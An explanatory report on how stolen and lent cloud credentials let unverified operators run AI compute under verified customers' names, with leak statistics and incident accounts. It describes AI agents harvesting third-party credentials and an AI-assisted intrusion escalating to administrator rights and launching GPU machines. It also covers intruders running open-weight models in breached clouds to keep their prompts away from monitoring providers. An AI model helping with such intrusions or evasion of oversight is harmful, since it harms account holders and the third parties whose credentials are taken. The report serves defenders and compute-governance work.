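# Compromised cloud accounts and the limits of identity-based compute screening

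## What customer screening establishes and what it leaves open

Businesses use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish and record who their customers are. Banks developed these checks, largely to combat money laundering, and researchers and the US government have since proposed similar ones for companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence. Such a company would verify the identity of the account holder, the person or organisation that opened the account and pays the bill, and use it to decide who may rent and how much. But anyone who obtains a working password or key can start machines in the account from almost anywhere, and the provider's records will show the holder's name. The operator, whoever is issuing instructions through the account at a given moment, may be someone the provider has never checked.

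### Accounts, users and keys

In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the most basic kind of cloud service, customers rent computing, storage and networking over the internet. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes IaaS as servers for rent, on which customers run software and store data without maintaining the machines. The two kinds of cloud product that matter most for AI are GPU instances and hosted model services. A GPU instance is a rented virtual or physical server with graphics processors, chips suited to AI work, on which the customer can train or run its own model. With a hosted model service, the provider runs a finished language model on its own machines, and the customer sends it text and pays by the amount processed. One account often gives access to both.

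Opening an ordinary cloud account requires little information. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, asks for an email address, contact details, a payment method and a phone number that can receive a code, and says activation usually takes minutes. Companies that answered a consultation in 2021 told the Bureau of Industry and Security that providers do not all collect the same data before opening an account, though they normally require an email address and a means of payment.

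The account holder creates users within the account, each of which may be a person or a piece of software. AWS's guide *IAM users* explains that users don't need a payment method and that everything they do is billed to the account. A new user can do nothing until someone grants it permissions, so how useful a stolen credential is depends on which user it belonged to. One user may only be able to read a single file store, while another can launch servers.

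A credential is anything that lets its bearer act in the account. People usually type a password. Software signs its requests with an access key, which at AWS is a pair of long strings, an identifier and a secret. Access keys do not expire, and AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* warns customers that giving one to an outsider might give that person permanent access. A session token is a credential that the provider issues after a login, or to a program that needs temporary access. AWS lets these tokens last from a few minutes to several hours and recommends them over permanent keys. A token works for whoever holds it until it expires or someone revokes it.

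### What KYC collects, and why

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI compute would require much more information than an ordinary sign-up. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that US providers record a company's registration, directors and board, identify its key personnel and beneficial owners (the individuals who ultimately own or control it), verify all this against government registries, and ask what the computing is for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same core of ownership, personnel and stated purpose. Egan and Heim's scheme requires the checks before a customer's total use crosses a threshold set near the amount of compute used for the largest models, and some monitoring continues afterwards. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have applied to foreign infrastructure-as-a-service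 (IaaS) customers more generally, requiring fewer details when they opened an account. The purposes are to let governments see who is developing the most capable models, keep out parties under export restrictions, and make it possible to cut off customers who break the rules. Export control already relies on such information. The US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 depends on where a data center's customers, or their parent companies, are headquartered, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

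### From a legal person to a running job

Four links connect the legal person in the customer file to a job on a GPU: person to account, account to credential, credential to session, and session to job. Different parties vouch for these links.

KYC checks establish the link between a person and an account. For individuals, this is called identity proofing, which the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as collecting, validating and verifying information about someone to gain assurance in the identity they claim. For companies, the provider also uses corporate registries and ownership records. These checks can be thorough, but the people they identify are directors, senior managers and owners, who seldom launch training runs. The person operating an organisation's account is therefore usually not named in the KYC records, even when nothing has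 gone wrong.

The account holder's administrators create the users and keys and decide who gets them, and the provider does not ordinarily verify those people's identities. At AWS, the user's name is a label the customer chooses, and AWS advises against putting personally identifying information in it because the name appears in other identifiers. A provider can therefore have a complete and current KYC file on the account holder without knowing who holds a particular user's credentials.

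Authentication, the check made at login or on each signed request, covers the link from credential to session. In NIST's definition, a claimant proves "possession and control" of something bound to the account to demonstrate that they are its subscriber. The computer tests possession, and the inference that the possessor is the subscriber holds only while nobody else has the credential. A second factor, such as a code from a phone, makes the inference safer because a thief would need it too. It gives less protection once a session is under way, because the user's software then presents a session secret as proof of the login, and someone who steals that secret may not need to log in. An access key can also be used without a login, since the program signs each request and there may be no person present to enter a code.

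The last link is between the session and the job. Providers meter the type of chip and the hours it runs because they bill for them, but they see much less of the work itself. According to Egan and Heim, privacy and confidentiality terms keep providers from inspecting customers' system-level activity, and some providers sell "confidential compute", which is designed to make such inspection technically impossible. A provider can therefore establish that eight GPUs ran for a weekend without learning what ran on them or for whom.

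A well-run provider can verify its customer, authenticate every request and meter every chip, and still be unable to identify who is operating the account. Attributing use to the verified customer assumes that the customer still controls its credentials. This matters for proposals that build on usage logs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers tie all use to verified identities, so that access to powerful compute becomes "traceable, auditable, and revocable". A provider can still revoke access after credentials are stolen, because it can shut the account whoever is using it. Tracing is weaker, because the identity records lead only to the account holder.

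### An example: the university lab

Suppose that a university laboratory rents GPU instances from a provider that applies full KYC. The provider has confirmed the university's legal status, its officers and the stated purpose, which is research on protein structures. A doctoral student sets up a software user called "train-pipeline", gives it permission to launch GPU servers, and creates an access key for it. A stranger in another country gets hold of the key. Late on a Friday the stranger uses it to start a server with eight GPUs, runs it for 60 hours and shuts it down. (The lab and its stranger are invented, and the records below follow AWS's formats and terms.)

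The customer file would still show the university, and every entry in it would still be true. Nobody would have opened an account, changed an owner or altered the stated purpose, so nothing would prompt the provider to review the customer again. An auditor who rechecked the documents would pass them.

The login record is more detailed, although there was no login, only signed requests in the account's activity log. Each AWS log entry describes the identity that made the request and the credentials it used, in fields documented in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. For the stranger's requests, these fields would show an ordinary user of the account, the name "train-pipeline", the lab's account number and, normally, the identifier of the student's key. The student's own program would have produced the same values on Friday afternoon. Two other fields record the source address and the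 software used, and these might differ. The lab's requests usually come from the campus network, and these came from elsewhere at an odd hour. That is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't establish who made the requests. The student might be travelling or working through a rented server, and the stranger might route traffic through a machine near the university.

AWS offers a stricter setting for temporary credentials. An administrator can require users to declare a source identity when they take on a role, and the log then records that identity with everything they do in the role. The lab could use this to tell which user's credentials began a session, but not whether a stranger was using them, because the log would show the same name either way.

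AWS would bill the university for 60 hours of an eight-GPU server. It normally bills monthly, so unless the lab checks its spending more often, the lab may not find out until weeks after the stranger has left. The charge is probably valid, because under the June 2026 version of the AWS customer agreement, the account holder is responsible for all activity in the account, authorised or not, except to the extent that AWS's own breach caused it.

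A regulator's figures would inherit the mistake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers work out each customer's compute from usage records and report it twice a year, by this formula:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, the unit in which researchers count AI training compute. If each of the stranger's GPUs has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40 percent utilisation, 8 GPUs running for the weekend's 216,000 seconds perform 10^15 × 0.4 × 216,000 × 8, or about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. The report would attribute all of it to the university. The total would be right, but a restricted party could use compute this way without any of it counting towards its own limit.

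### Four cases that look alike

An outsider can run jobs under a verified customer's name without anyone having stolen a key. At least four situations can produce much the same records, with valid credentials and bills in the customer's name.

| Case | Identity in the customer file | Holder's part | Standing with the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised account | Genuine | Unaware, at least at first | Unauthorised use |
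| Mule account | Genuine | Knowingly sells or lends access | Breach of the usual terms |
| Account opened with a false identity | Invented, or taken from someone else | The named holder does not exist or did not open the account | Fraud at sign-up |
| Lawful reseller's customer | Genuine, but the reseller's | Supplies the access as a business | Permitted by agreement |

A mule and an authorized reseller can do the same thing technically: each is a verified account holder who gives someone else a key and is billed for its use. The difference is whether the contract allows it. AWS's standard agreement forbids customers to resell its services or to sell or transfer their credentials, although they may disclose a private key to agents and subcontractors working for them. Resellers operate under other terms. In access terms for US federal agencies, AWS (2020) allowed a reseller to give its customer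 keys that reach AWS directly through the reseller's own account. An activity log does not include the contract, so the log alone cannot show whether the holder was allowed to share the key.

The cases need different remedies. A false identity is a failure of the first link, and the natural remedy is stricter identity proofing at sign-up. Shell companies pose a similar problem because the registration is real but the true owner is hidden, which is why KYC proposals would have providers identify beneficial owners. For resellers, the remedy is to extend the same check to the reseller's customers. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that US providers make their foreign resellers do this.

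This reference concerns compromised accounts and mule accounts. In both, the identity check was correct, and collecting more documents at sign-up would only confirm the same name. KYC may deter some would-be mules, who know that the provider has their details. The two kinds of account otherwise need different treatment. The owner of a compromised account, such as a university, wants the intruder gone and will change its keys and call the provider once it notices the charges. A mule has no such reason to complain, and if the provider asks for new proof of identity, the mule can supply a genuine one and then hand the session back to the person using the account.

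## How cloud credentials leak and are stolen

A cloud account is compromised when someone obtains a working credential without the holder's authorisation. Sometimes an employee publishes a key by mistake and a stranger copies it. In other cases a thief takes the credential from a laptop, talks an employee into giving it up, or steals it from a supplier. Whoever has the credential can use it without the holder's identity documents, and it may keep working for an hour or for many years, depending mainly on its type and on whether anyone revokes it.

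### Keys in code repositories

Programmers store code in repositories, which keep a record of every change. A program that uses a cloud service needs a key, and the quickest place to put it is in the code. If the repository is public, as many on the hosting site GitHub are, anyone can copy the key and sign requests with it from their own computer until someone disables it.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed keys, scans new public commits (saved changes) on GitHub and publishes an annual count of leaked secrets. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports about 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. A secret here is any password, key or token for any service, so cloud keys are only part of the total. The scanner recognises many keys by their fixed format, and a machine-learning filter discards strings that merely look like secrets. Public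 commits rose by 43 percent, which accounts for much of the growth and means that secrets per commit fell slightly. Leaked keys for AI services grew much faster, by 81 percent to 1,275,105, including about 113,000 for the Chinese model developer DeepSeek.

GitGuardian also retests credentials it found in earlier years. Of those it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and more than 64 percent in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of the credentials that still worked in January 2025 stopped working over the following year.

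The best figures for AWS keys alone come from *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, by Truffle Security, another secret-scanning company. On August 10, 2026, the company retested 10,616 keys that its scanners had found in public code, datasets and software packages over four years, and AWS still accepted 88 percent of them. That rate is not directly comparable with GitGuardian's, because GitGuardian followed one group of credentials from 2022, while Truffle Security's keys surfaced at various times up to August 2026. Among the 2,903 live keys with readable creation dates, the median age was five years.

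A key that AWS accepts may not be able to do much. AWS had already restricted 12 percent of the live user keys after detecting the exposure. Among the accounts whose spending the researchers could read, the median bill for July 2026 was three cents, which suggests that many leaked keys belong to abandoned experiments. But 768 of the live keys gave full control of a company's AWS account, and 50 accounts had spent more than $1,000 that month. A small bill is also a poor guide to what a thief could start, since that depends on the account's limits.

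Credentials also leak on code-hosting sites other than GitHub. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) reports that a scan of 7.25 million repositories on Gitee, a Chinese hosting site, found about one working credential for every 275 repositories. The credentials included keys for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

Owners who notice a leak often fail to fix it. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* examined more than 22,000 working secrets on two other hosting sites and found that most developers who tried to fix a leak overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history. None of these steps disables the key, so anyone who has already copied it can keep using it.

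Keys are even more common in private repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6 percent of public ones. It also found that 28 percent of the internal incidents it recorded came from chat, ticketing and documentation tools, with no code involved. Outsiders can't normally read these repositories and tools, but an intruder who gets into one may steal many credentials.

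### Public storage, websites and packaged software

Some organisations unknowingly leave a cloud storage folder open to the internet. Others build keys into software they distribute. A browser downloads a website's code to run it, so every visitor receives any key in that code, and everyone who installs a packaged program gets the keys in it. Anyone who extracts such a key can use it as the program would.

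*Keys on Doormats* (2026) tracked working credentials exposed on websites across nine archived snapshots of the web. The credentials stayed public for 12 months on average and up to 60 months. Only 10 percent disappeared in the first month. Cloud keys disappeared sooner than keys for services such as Slack, perhaps because some providers look for exposed keys and revoke them. The study measured how long keys stayed public, but a key can keep working after its owner removes it from the page.

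GitGuardian searched for code servers and software stores that organisations had left open by mistake. It found 80,000 credentials, of which about 10,000 worked. Many were in Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Of the cloud credentials in these images, 60 percent were valid. Within weeks, some owners had closed off their image stores, but in several cases the credentials still worked.

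People look through open cloud storage. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes an experiment with decoy AWS storage folders containing a text file with a password for a decoy server. The researchers changed the password every hour so that they could trace a login to the network address that had read the file, even if the login came from a different address. Thousands of addresses contacted the folders. According to APNIC's 2024 article on the study, visitors found the folders by guessing their names, and people with malicious intent read the sensitive files.

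### How soon strangers try an exposed key

Several other researchers have planted decoy keys, which open nothing valuable but trigger an alert when used. Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) timed the first use of a key on GitHub. The security firm Cybenari, whose results appear in ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds*, left credentials in many kinds of public places and recorded the fastest access in each. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) put AWS keys in 75 private repositories and made each one public for a set time, from 60 seconds to 12 hours. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a decoy AI server that ran for five days with AWS keys in its configuration files, with timing that began only when a visitor read a key.

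| Test | Where the key was | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Orca Security | GitHub | 2 minutes |
| Cybenari, in ThreatDown | GitHub | 127 seconds |
| Cybenari, in ThreatDown | Two public registries of code packages | Under 60 seconds and 119 seconds |
| Cybenari, in ThreatDown | A web server | 47 hours |
| Cybenari, in ThreatDown | Docker Hub, a public store of Docker images | 6.9 days |
| Codatus | Repositories switched from private to public | 6 minutes |
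| CyberDesserts | Files on an exposed server | 30 to 105 seconds after reading in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |

Most of these are the fastest results from small tests, so a typical leak may take longer to attract anyone. The Codatus tester, posting as peternovakdev, wrote that most first contacts came after about eight minutes. The first user is also not always a thief. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, posted AWS keys on GitHub, almost all the attempts to use them came from a single company.

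The first use of a leaked key is usually just a check that it works. One visitor to the CyberDesserts server spent six minutes finding out what its key could reach. It tried storage, email and messaging services but did not try to start a server. The tests are better evidence that automated systems collect and check keys within minutes than that anyone later uses those keys to run AI workloads.

Hiding a leaked key does not end the risk. Some of the machines that used the CyberDesserts keys had never visited the decoy server, so someone must have passed the keys on. Attempts to use them continued for at least 17 hours after the server went offline. An owner who discovers a leak the next morning should assume that strangers already have the key.

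### Malware that collects saved logins

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, keys and session tokens from an infected computer. It often finds several kinds of credentials at once, because developers' tools store them in files so that users do not have to log in for every task.

IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) summarises a study by the cloud security firm Wiz, which used a threat-intelligence service's records of infected machines. AWS credentials made up 46 percent of the stolen secrets, Google Cloud credentials 13 percent and keys for AI platforms about 5 percent. These figures do not measure the share of all cloud accounts that thieves can enter. Wiz found that some of the malware was disguised as computer game files, a sign that attackers are targeting developers' personal machines, which are often less protected than work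 machines.

A stolen session token lets a thief use an account without entering a password or second factor, because the victim has already completed the login. Temporary AWS credentials expire within hours, but the victim's computer may also hold a saved sign-in that can obtain new ones for up to 90 days. Google Cloud's equivalent saved sign-in generally works until an administrator revokes it. Removing malware from the computer does not cancel any of these credentials.

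### Phishing and stolen sessions

Phishing gets around technical protections by deceiving a person who has access. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes several cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Callers posed as employees and persuaded help-desk staff to reset passwords and second factors. Others posed as the help desk and persuaded employees to authorise a legitimate data-export tool, which they then used to extract company data. Another group bombarded victims with login prompts, hoping they would approve one.

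When a caller asks for a reset, the employer's help desk checks the caller's identity, but it has no access to the provider's KYC file and may know the employee only by name. An impostor who gets the reset can give the provider a correct password and second factor, and keeps access until somebody notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days across all its 2025 investigations, including those outside the cloud. The median for espionage was 122 days.

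Some people hand over sessions knowingly. Google Cloud reports that criminals paid contractors to save browser records containing session tokens for systems at the companies they worked for. This falls between a compromised account and a mule account, because an authorised person sells the access without the account holder's knowledge.

### Suppliers and poisoned software

Many companies give suppliers standing access to their cloud accounts so that, for example, an analytics service can read their data. A thief who steals a supplier's credentials may be able to enter every customer's account. The cloud provider sees requests from a party that each customer has approved, and the thief does not need the customers' own passwords or second factors. Capstone Technologies Group's *TruffleHog-Linked Hackers Exploit Trusted AWS Access to Breach Cloud Environments* describes how intruders used credentials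 stolen from the data company Qubole to enter its customers' AWS accounts.

Suppliers may also hold copies of their customers' keys. GitGuardian reports that in October 2025 thieves took data from 28,000 repositories belonging to the consulting arm of the software company Red Hat, affecting about 800 organisations. The thieves claimed to have used keys from the files to get into customers' systems. Keys taken this way can be used long after the theft. Google Cloud describes an intruder who got into an organisation in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked three years earlier, in an incident at a password-management company.

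Attackers also plant malware in free software packages that other programs depend on. A developer who installs or updates the package runs the malware, which searches the machine for keys. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a criminal group did this in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used program for sending requests to language models. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines in another such attack and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Of those machines, 59 percent were build runners, which compile and test software automatically.

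### Harvesting with AI agents

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that an attacker had used AI agents to gather thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker, who Google suspects was seeking money, first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and there combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents then scanned for targets and collected credentials, correcting errors and switching network addresses without human help. Techzine adds that the credentials belonged to third parties.

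A person still had to break in and set the system up. Google called the campaign "agent-enabled", according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, and SiliconANGLE reports that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. The main change was speed, which leaves defenders less time to react. The campaign also made the source addresses in activity logs less useful as a clue, because its traffic came from the first victim's own addresses and looked to recipients like that of an ordinary business.

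A larger campaign came to light at the end of November. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* reports that attackers with AI assistance exploited a flaw in common web software to steal more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims, including keys for cloud infrastructure and AI platforms. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, counts the victims as servers and says the campaign lasted ten days. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, reports that the servers belonged to more than 400 organisations and that the attackers tested the credentials and stockpiled the valuable ones. The flaw had been public for about a year.

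### How common each route is

No survey covers all cloud break-ins, and the published figures on initial access (how an intruder first gets in) come from companies that see different victims. Google Cloud gives two sets of figures for the second half of 2025. One covers incidents among its own customers, and the other covers Mandiant's cases involving major cloud platforms and online business software from any provider. *M-Trends* covers all of Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, including many on companies' own networks.

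| Whose incidents | Ways in |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud's customers (a subset) | Software flaws 44.5%; weak or absent credentials 27.2%; misconfiguration 21.0%; exposed interfaces 4.9%; other 2.5% |
| Mandiant's cloud and online-software cases, in Google Cloud | Phishing 31%; third parties 21%; stolen credentials 21%; malicious insiders 7%; poisoned software 3%; misconfiguration 7%; software flaws 2%; other 8% |
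| All of Mandiant's 2025 investigations | Software flaws 32%; voice phishing 11%; email phishing 6%; remainder by other routes |

The first five items in the second row, which Google Cloud groups as identity problems, add up to 83 percent. Software flaws account for 2 percent of Mandiant's cases but 44.5 percent of the incidents among Google's own customers. The two samples contain different kinds of attack. Many of the Google customers were running unpatched programs on rented servers, where automated attacks can find them. Mandiant's clients call in investigators, often after a large theft of data from services such as Salesforce, which intruders enter by logging in.

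Neither figure measures stolen AI compute. Data theft was the aim in 73 percent of Mandiant's cloud cases. Intruders took over the victim's resources in only 5 percent, and the examples given were phishing and spam text messages. The categories also cover only the first step of an intrusion. React2Keys would be counted under software flaws because it began with one, although its purpose was to collect credentials for other accounts. There can therefore be a good deal of credential theft even when stolen credentials account for a small share of first steps.

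### Software identities

Many leaked credentials belong to accounts that customers create for programs, such as backup jobs, websites, build runners and training runs. GitGuardian and other security companies call these accounts non-human identities. Nobody is there to answer a phone prompt when a program logs in, so it has to use credentials stored on its machine. If the customer stored a second secret beside the first, a thief could copy both.

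The same key may also sit in a program's code, in a settings file and on every server that runs the program. In the attack data that GitGuardian analysed, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Replacing a key means finding every copy, and missing one may stop a service that customers depend on, so many teams leave the key in place. Of the 2,903 AWS keys that Truffle Security could check, 86 percent belonged to users with no newer key. Of the problems with software identities that GitGuardian flagged for its customers, 60 percent were secrets still in use long after they should have been replaced.

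Identity-based screening is harder to apply when a program logs in with a key. A provider that doubts a person's login can ask for fresh proof of identity, but a program can't supply it. The provider can instead contact the account holder or block the key, though blocking it may also stop a legitimate job.

Customers can avoid permanent keys by having the cloud provider issue short-lived credentials to machines it recognises, which sharply limits how long a copied credential works. Short-lived credentials give less protection against someone who controls a trusted machine, who can request new ones as the old ones expire. Google Cloud describes an attack that began with a compromised software package on a developer's computer and abused the trust between the victim's automated build system and its cloud account. The intruder had full administrative control of the account in less than 72 hours.

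## Hijacked accounts used to run GPU machines

An intruder with a working credential can start machines within minutes. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) found valid accounts and credential abuse in every observed case where an attacker got past the edge of a cloud environment. Most cloud intruders are after data, but some want to use the machines. In the cases published since late 2025, these intruders mined cryptocurrency, ran language models and, in one instance, prepared to train a model.

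### The intrusion of 28 November 2025

Sysdig, a cloud security company, published an unusually detailed report on an intruder who started a large GPU machine in someone else's AWS account. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs the attack, which lasted an hour and 51 minutes, from the account's activity log.

The intruder searched for storage folders with names typical of AI tools and found the credentials in some that the victim had left open to the public. These folders also held reference material for AI models. The credentials belonged to a software user that the victim had probably created to automate work with Amazon Bedrock, AWS's hosted model service. This user could read much of the account and change some of the small programs in it, but was not an administrator.

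The intruder got administrator rights in about eight minutes. After looking through the account's services and trying several roles (sets of permissions that a user can take on temporarily), the intruder rewrote a small program in the account. That program ran with administrator rights, so it could issue a new key for an existing administrator. The intruder first tried a user who had "admin" in its name but no administrator rights, and a later attempt with another user worked. Eleven minutes in, the intruder created a new user with full control of the account.

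Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote the code and helped make decisions during the attack. The code was fully commented and appeared very quickly. The intruder also tried to enter AWS accounts outside the victim's organisation. Two of these were numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321, the sort of placeholder a language model might invent.

The intruder used 19 identities in all. Five were users, four of which already existed, and the other 14 were sessions under six of the account's roles. A tool changed the source address with every request, and 14 of the 18 addresses that Brucato and Clark list belonged to VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. Someone checking the log for one suspicious user or address would have seen only part of the activity.

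The intruder copied stored secrets, logs and program code, and 58 minutes in, began calling models on Bedrock, which it did 13 times. Finally, at an hour and 42 minutes, the intruder tried to start a P5, a powerful type of GPU instance, under the name "stevan-gpu-monster". Five attempts failed because AWS had too little capacity. The intruder then started a less powerful instance with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, which cost $32.77 an hour, or roughly $23,600 a month, but shut it down five minutes later. Brucato and Clark could not establish why. The intruder lost access to the account soon afterwards.

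The five requests failed with an error that means AWS did not have enough free machines of that type in that location at the time. The error did not depend on who made the request, and the same request might have succeeded on another day.

### The training script

The intruder had also saved scripts in the victim's storage. One was written to set up an eight-GPU machine of the same type that had run for five minutes, install machine-learning software, load a partly trained model if one was available, and start training. The model's label suggests it was meant to have 12 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns), and the script was set to make 100 passes over the training data.

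The script could not have worked as written, because it was supposed to download its training code from a GitHub repository under Anthropic's name that does not exist. Brucato and Clark conclude that a language model made up the repository. They report no training. The script is evidence that someone considered training a model on a stolen machine, but the intruder would have had to find or write the training code first.

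Brucato and Clark could not tell whether the intruder meant to train a model or resell the machine. The script would have opened a workspace on the machine that anyone could reach over the internet without AWS credentials. Accompanying code would have saved the workspace's address in a file with the machine's specifications and hourly price. A seller could have passed the file to a buyer, but it would have been just as useful to an intruder working alone. The workspace would also have made the intruder harder to remove. Changing the account's keys would not have closed it, so the owner would have had to find the machine and shut it down or block access to it.

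### What the identity records would have shown

As in the university lab example, the attack would not have changed the customer's file, even if the provider had run full KYC checks. The activity log would have attributed every request to one of the customer's own users or roles. It would have shown an existing administrator creating the intruder's new user, and administrators routinely create users. The intruder named this user "backdoor-admin", which was a clue, but an intruder could choose an ordinary name instead.

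Customers must accept an agreement before using some Claude models on Bedrock. The intruder accepted it, so the records would have shown the customer agreeing to terms it may never have seen. Running the GPU machine for five minutes would have added about $2.73 to the bill, which few companies would notice.

AWS told reporters that misconfigured storage caused the incident and that it did not affect AWS's services or infrastructure, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026). This is consistent with Sysdig's account, in which the intruder used valid credentials throughout.

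### Cryptocurrency mining on stolen AWS credentials

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by running calculations, and if they use a stolen account, somebody else pays for the machines. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. Engineers on GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, noticed the same techniques in several customers' accounts. In each account, the attacker had valid credentials with near-administrator permissions and did not exploit a flaw in AWS itself.

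The attacker worked from an outside hosting company and began by looking up each account's quotas, the limits that AWS sets on how many machines a customer may run. The attacker then tested whether the stolen credentials could launch machines, without actually starting any. Miners were running within ten minutes of the first access.

The attacker used two AWS services. On the first, which runs packaged programs without the customer having to manage servers, the attacker sometimes created more than 50 clusters in a single attack. On the second, which rents out virtual servers, the attacker set up 14 groups that add machines automatically. Each group was set to start with 20 machines and could grow to 999, though 999 was only a limit the attacker entered. If all 14 groups had reached their starting size, they would have had 280 machines in total, but AWS does not say how many machines ran,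 in how many accounts or at what cost.

Quotas seem to have been the main limit on the attacker. When the automatic groups had used up their allowance, the attacker started more machines directly to use the remaining quota. A stolen account is therefore worth more to a miner if it has high quotas, as a large, long-standing customer's account may. If providers gave higher quotas to customers who passed stricter identity checks, those customers' credentials would become more attractive to thieves.

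The attacker used stolen credentials to request GPU and machine-learning instances for some of the groups, including the eight-A100 type that appears in the Sysdig case. These were requested as "spot" instances, spare machines that AWS rents at a discount and can take back at short notice. This suits mining, which loses little when a machine disappears. It is unclear how much of the mining used GPUs or how many GPU-hours the campaign consumed. The one mining program that AWS describes, which ran on the first service, used ordinary processor cores.

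The attacker also made the servers harder to shut down by switching on an AWS setting that protects against accidental deletion. It was on for every server in the campaign, and the owner had to switch it off before deleting them. A person can do this quickly, but an automatic clean-up program that isn't written to handle the setting may fail while the miners keep running. The attacker also left behind a program that anyone on the internet could trigger, and a new user with full access to AWS's email service, apparently for sending phishing messages.

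Cryptocurrency mining remained a common use of stolen cloud access in 2026. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers used hijacked AI gateways, which are programs that pass requests on to language models, for mining.

### Language models in breached clouds

Miners will run whatever earns coins. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on a group, UNC6508, that seems to have wanted AI specifically. Google links the group to China. According to SiliconANGLE, Google observed suspected activity in which the group installed open-weight models inside compromised cloud environments. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

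Running its own copy of a model kept the group's prompts away from companies that monitor how customers use their models. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the group also got the victims' computing power. Another case in the same Google report shows the benefit of avoiding a commercial model. An alleged China-linked espionage group used Gemini, Google's own model, to design a system for automated break-ins. Google noticed and disabled the accounts and other assets involved, and the group never got beyond trying to build the system.

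When an intruder runs an open-weight model on machines rented through a victim's cloud account, the model's developer receives no prompts to check. The cloud provider can see that the account is using its machines, but the account belongs to a genuine customer who may well have reasons to run AI. Identity checks at both companies would miss the intruder, who is not a customer of either.

Google's finding does not by itself establish that the group used a large amount of hardware, because some open-weight models fit on a single GPU or an ordinary computer, while others need a whole server of GPUs. Google also described the activity as suspected, which leaves some doubt about who was behind it.

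A separate intrusion in April 2026 shows more clearly that an intruder wanted GPUs for AI. The intruder found an exposed GitHub access token and used it to enter a victim's cloud environment. SiliconANGLE reports that the intruder then started high-performance GPU instances at the victim's expense. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, adds that the intruder turned on business AI services, installed tools for accessing models and requested higher GPU quotas to keep the unauthorised work going. Lojo (2026), in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*, reports that some of the software was for running AI agents, programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks.

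The quota request matters because it is one of the few points at which a provider might review a customer again. To expose the intruder, the provider would have had to ask someone at the company, through a channel the intruder did not control, whether the company had made the request. Rechecking the customer's documents would not have exposed the intruder.

### AI clusters taken over without a login

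Some attackers use other people's GPUs without any credentials. Ray is free software that spreads AI work across a group of computers. Its control panel accepts jobs from anyone who can connect to it, without a login. Ray's developers intend it for closed networks and tell users to secure it themselves, but many users leave the control panel open to the internet. Security databases list the missing login as a vulnerability, but the developers dispute that and regard it as part of the design.

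Researchers at the security company Oligo reported the first attacks on such clusters in March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in early November 2025. It may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent test jobs to many addresses to learn which clusters would run them. On the clusters that responded, another job counted the processors and GPUs and requested about 60 percent of them, perhaps so that the owner's work would keep running and nobody would investigate. Ray's scheduler then placed the attackers' program on every machine in the cluster.

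Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers particularly wanted clusters with A100 GPUs, which the researchers say rent for $3 to $4 an hour each. On one cluster, a hidden mining program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's control panel showed GPU use of 0 percent. The attackers gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes and set infected machines to fetch updates every 15 minutes. They also shut down rival groups' miners on the same clusters. After the code-hosting site GitLab removed their files on 5 November, they moved to GitHub within days.

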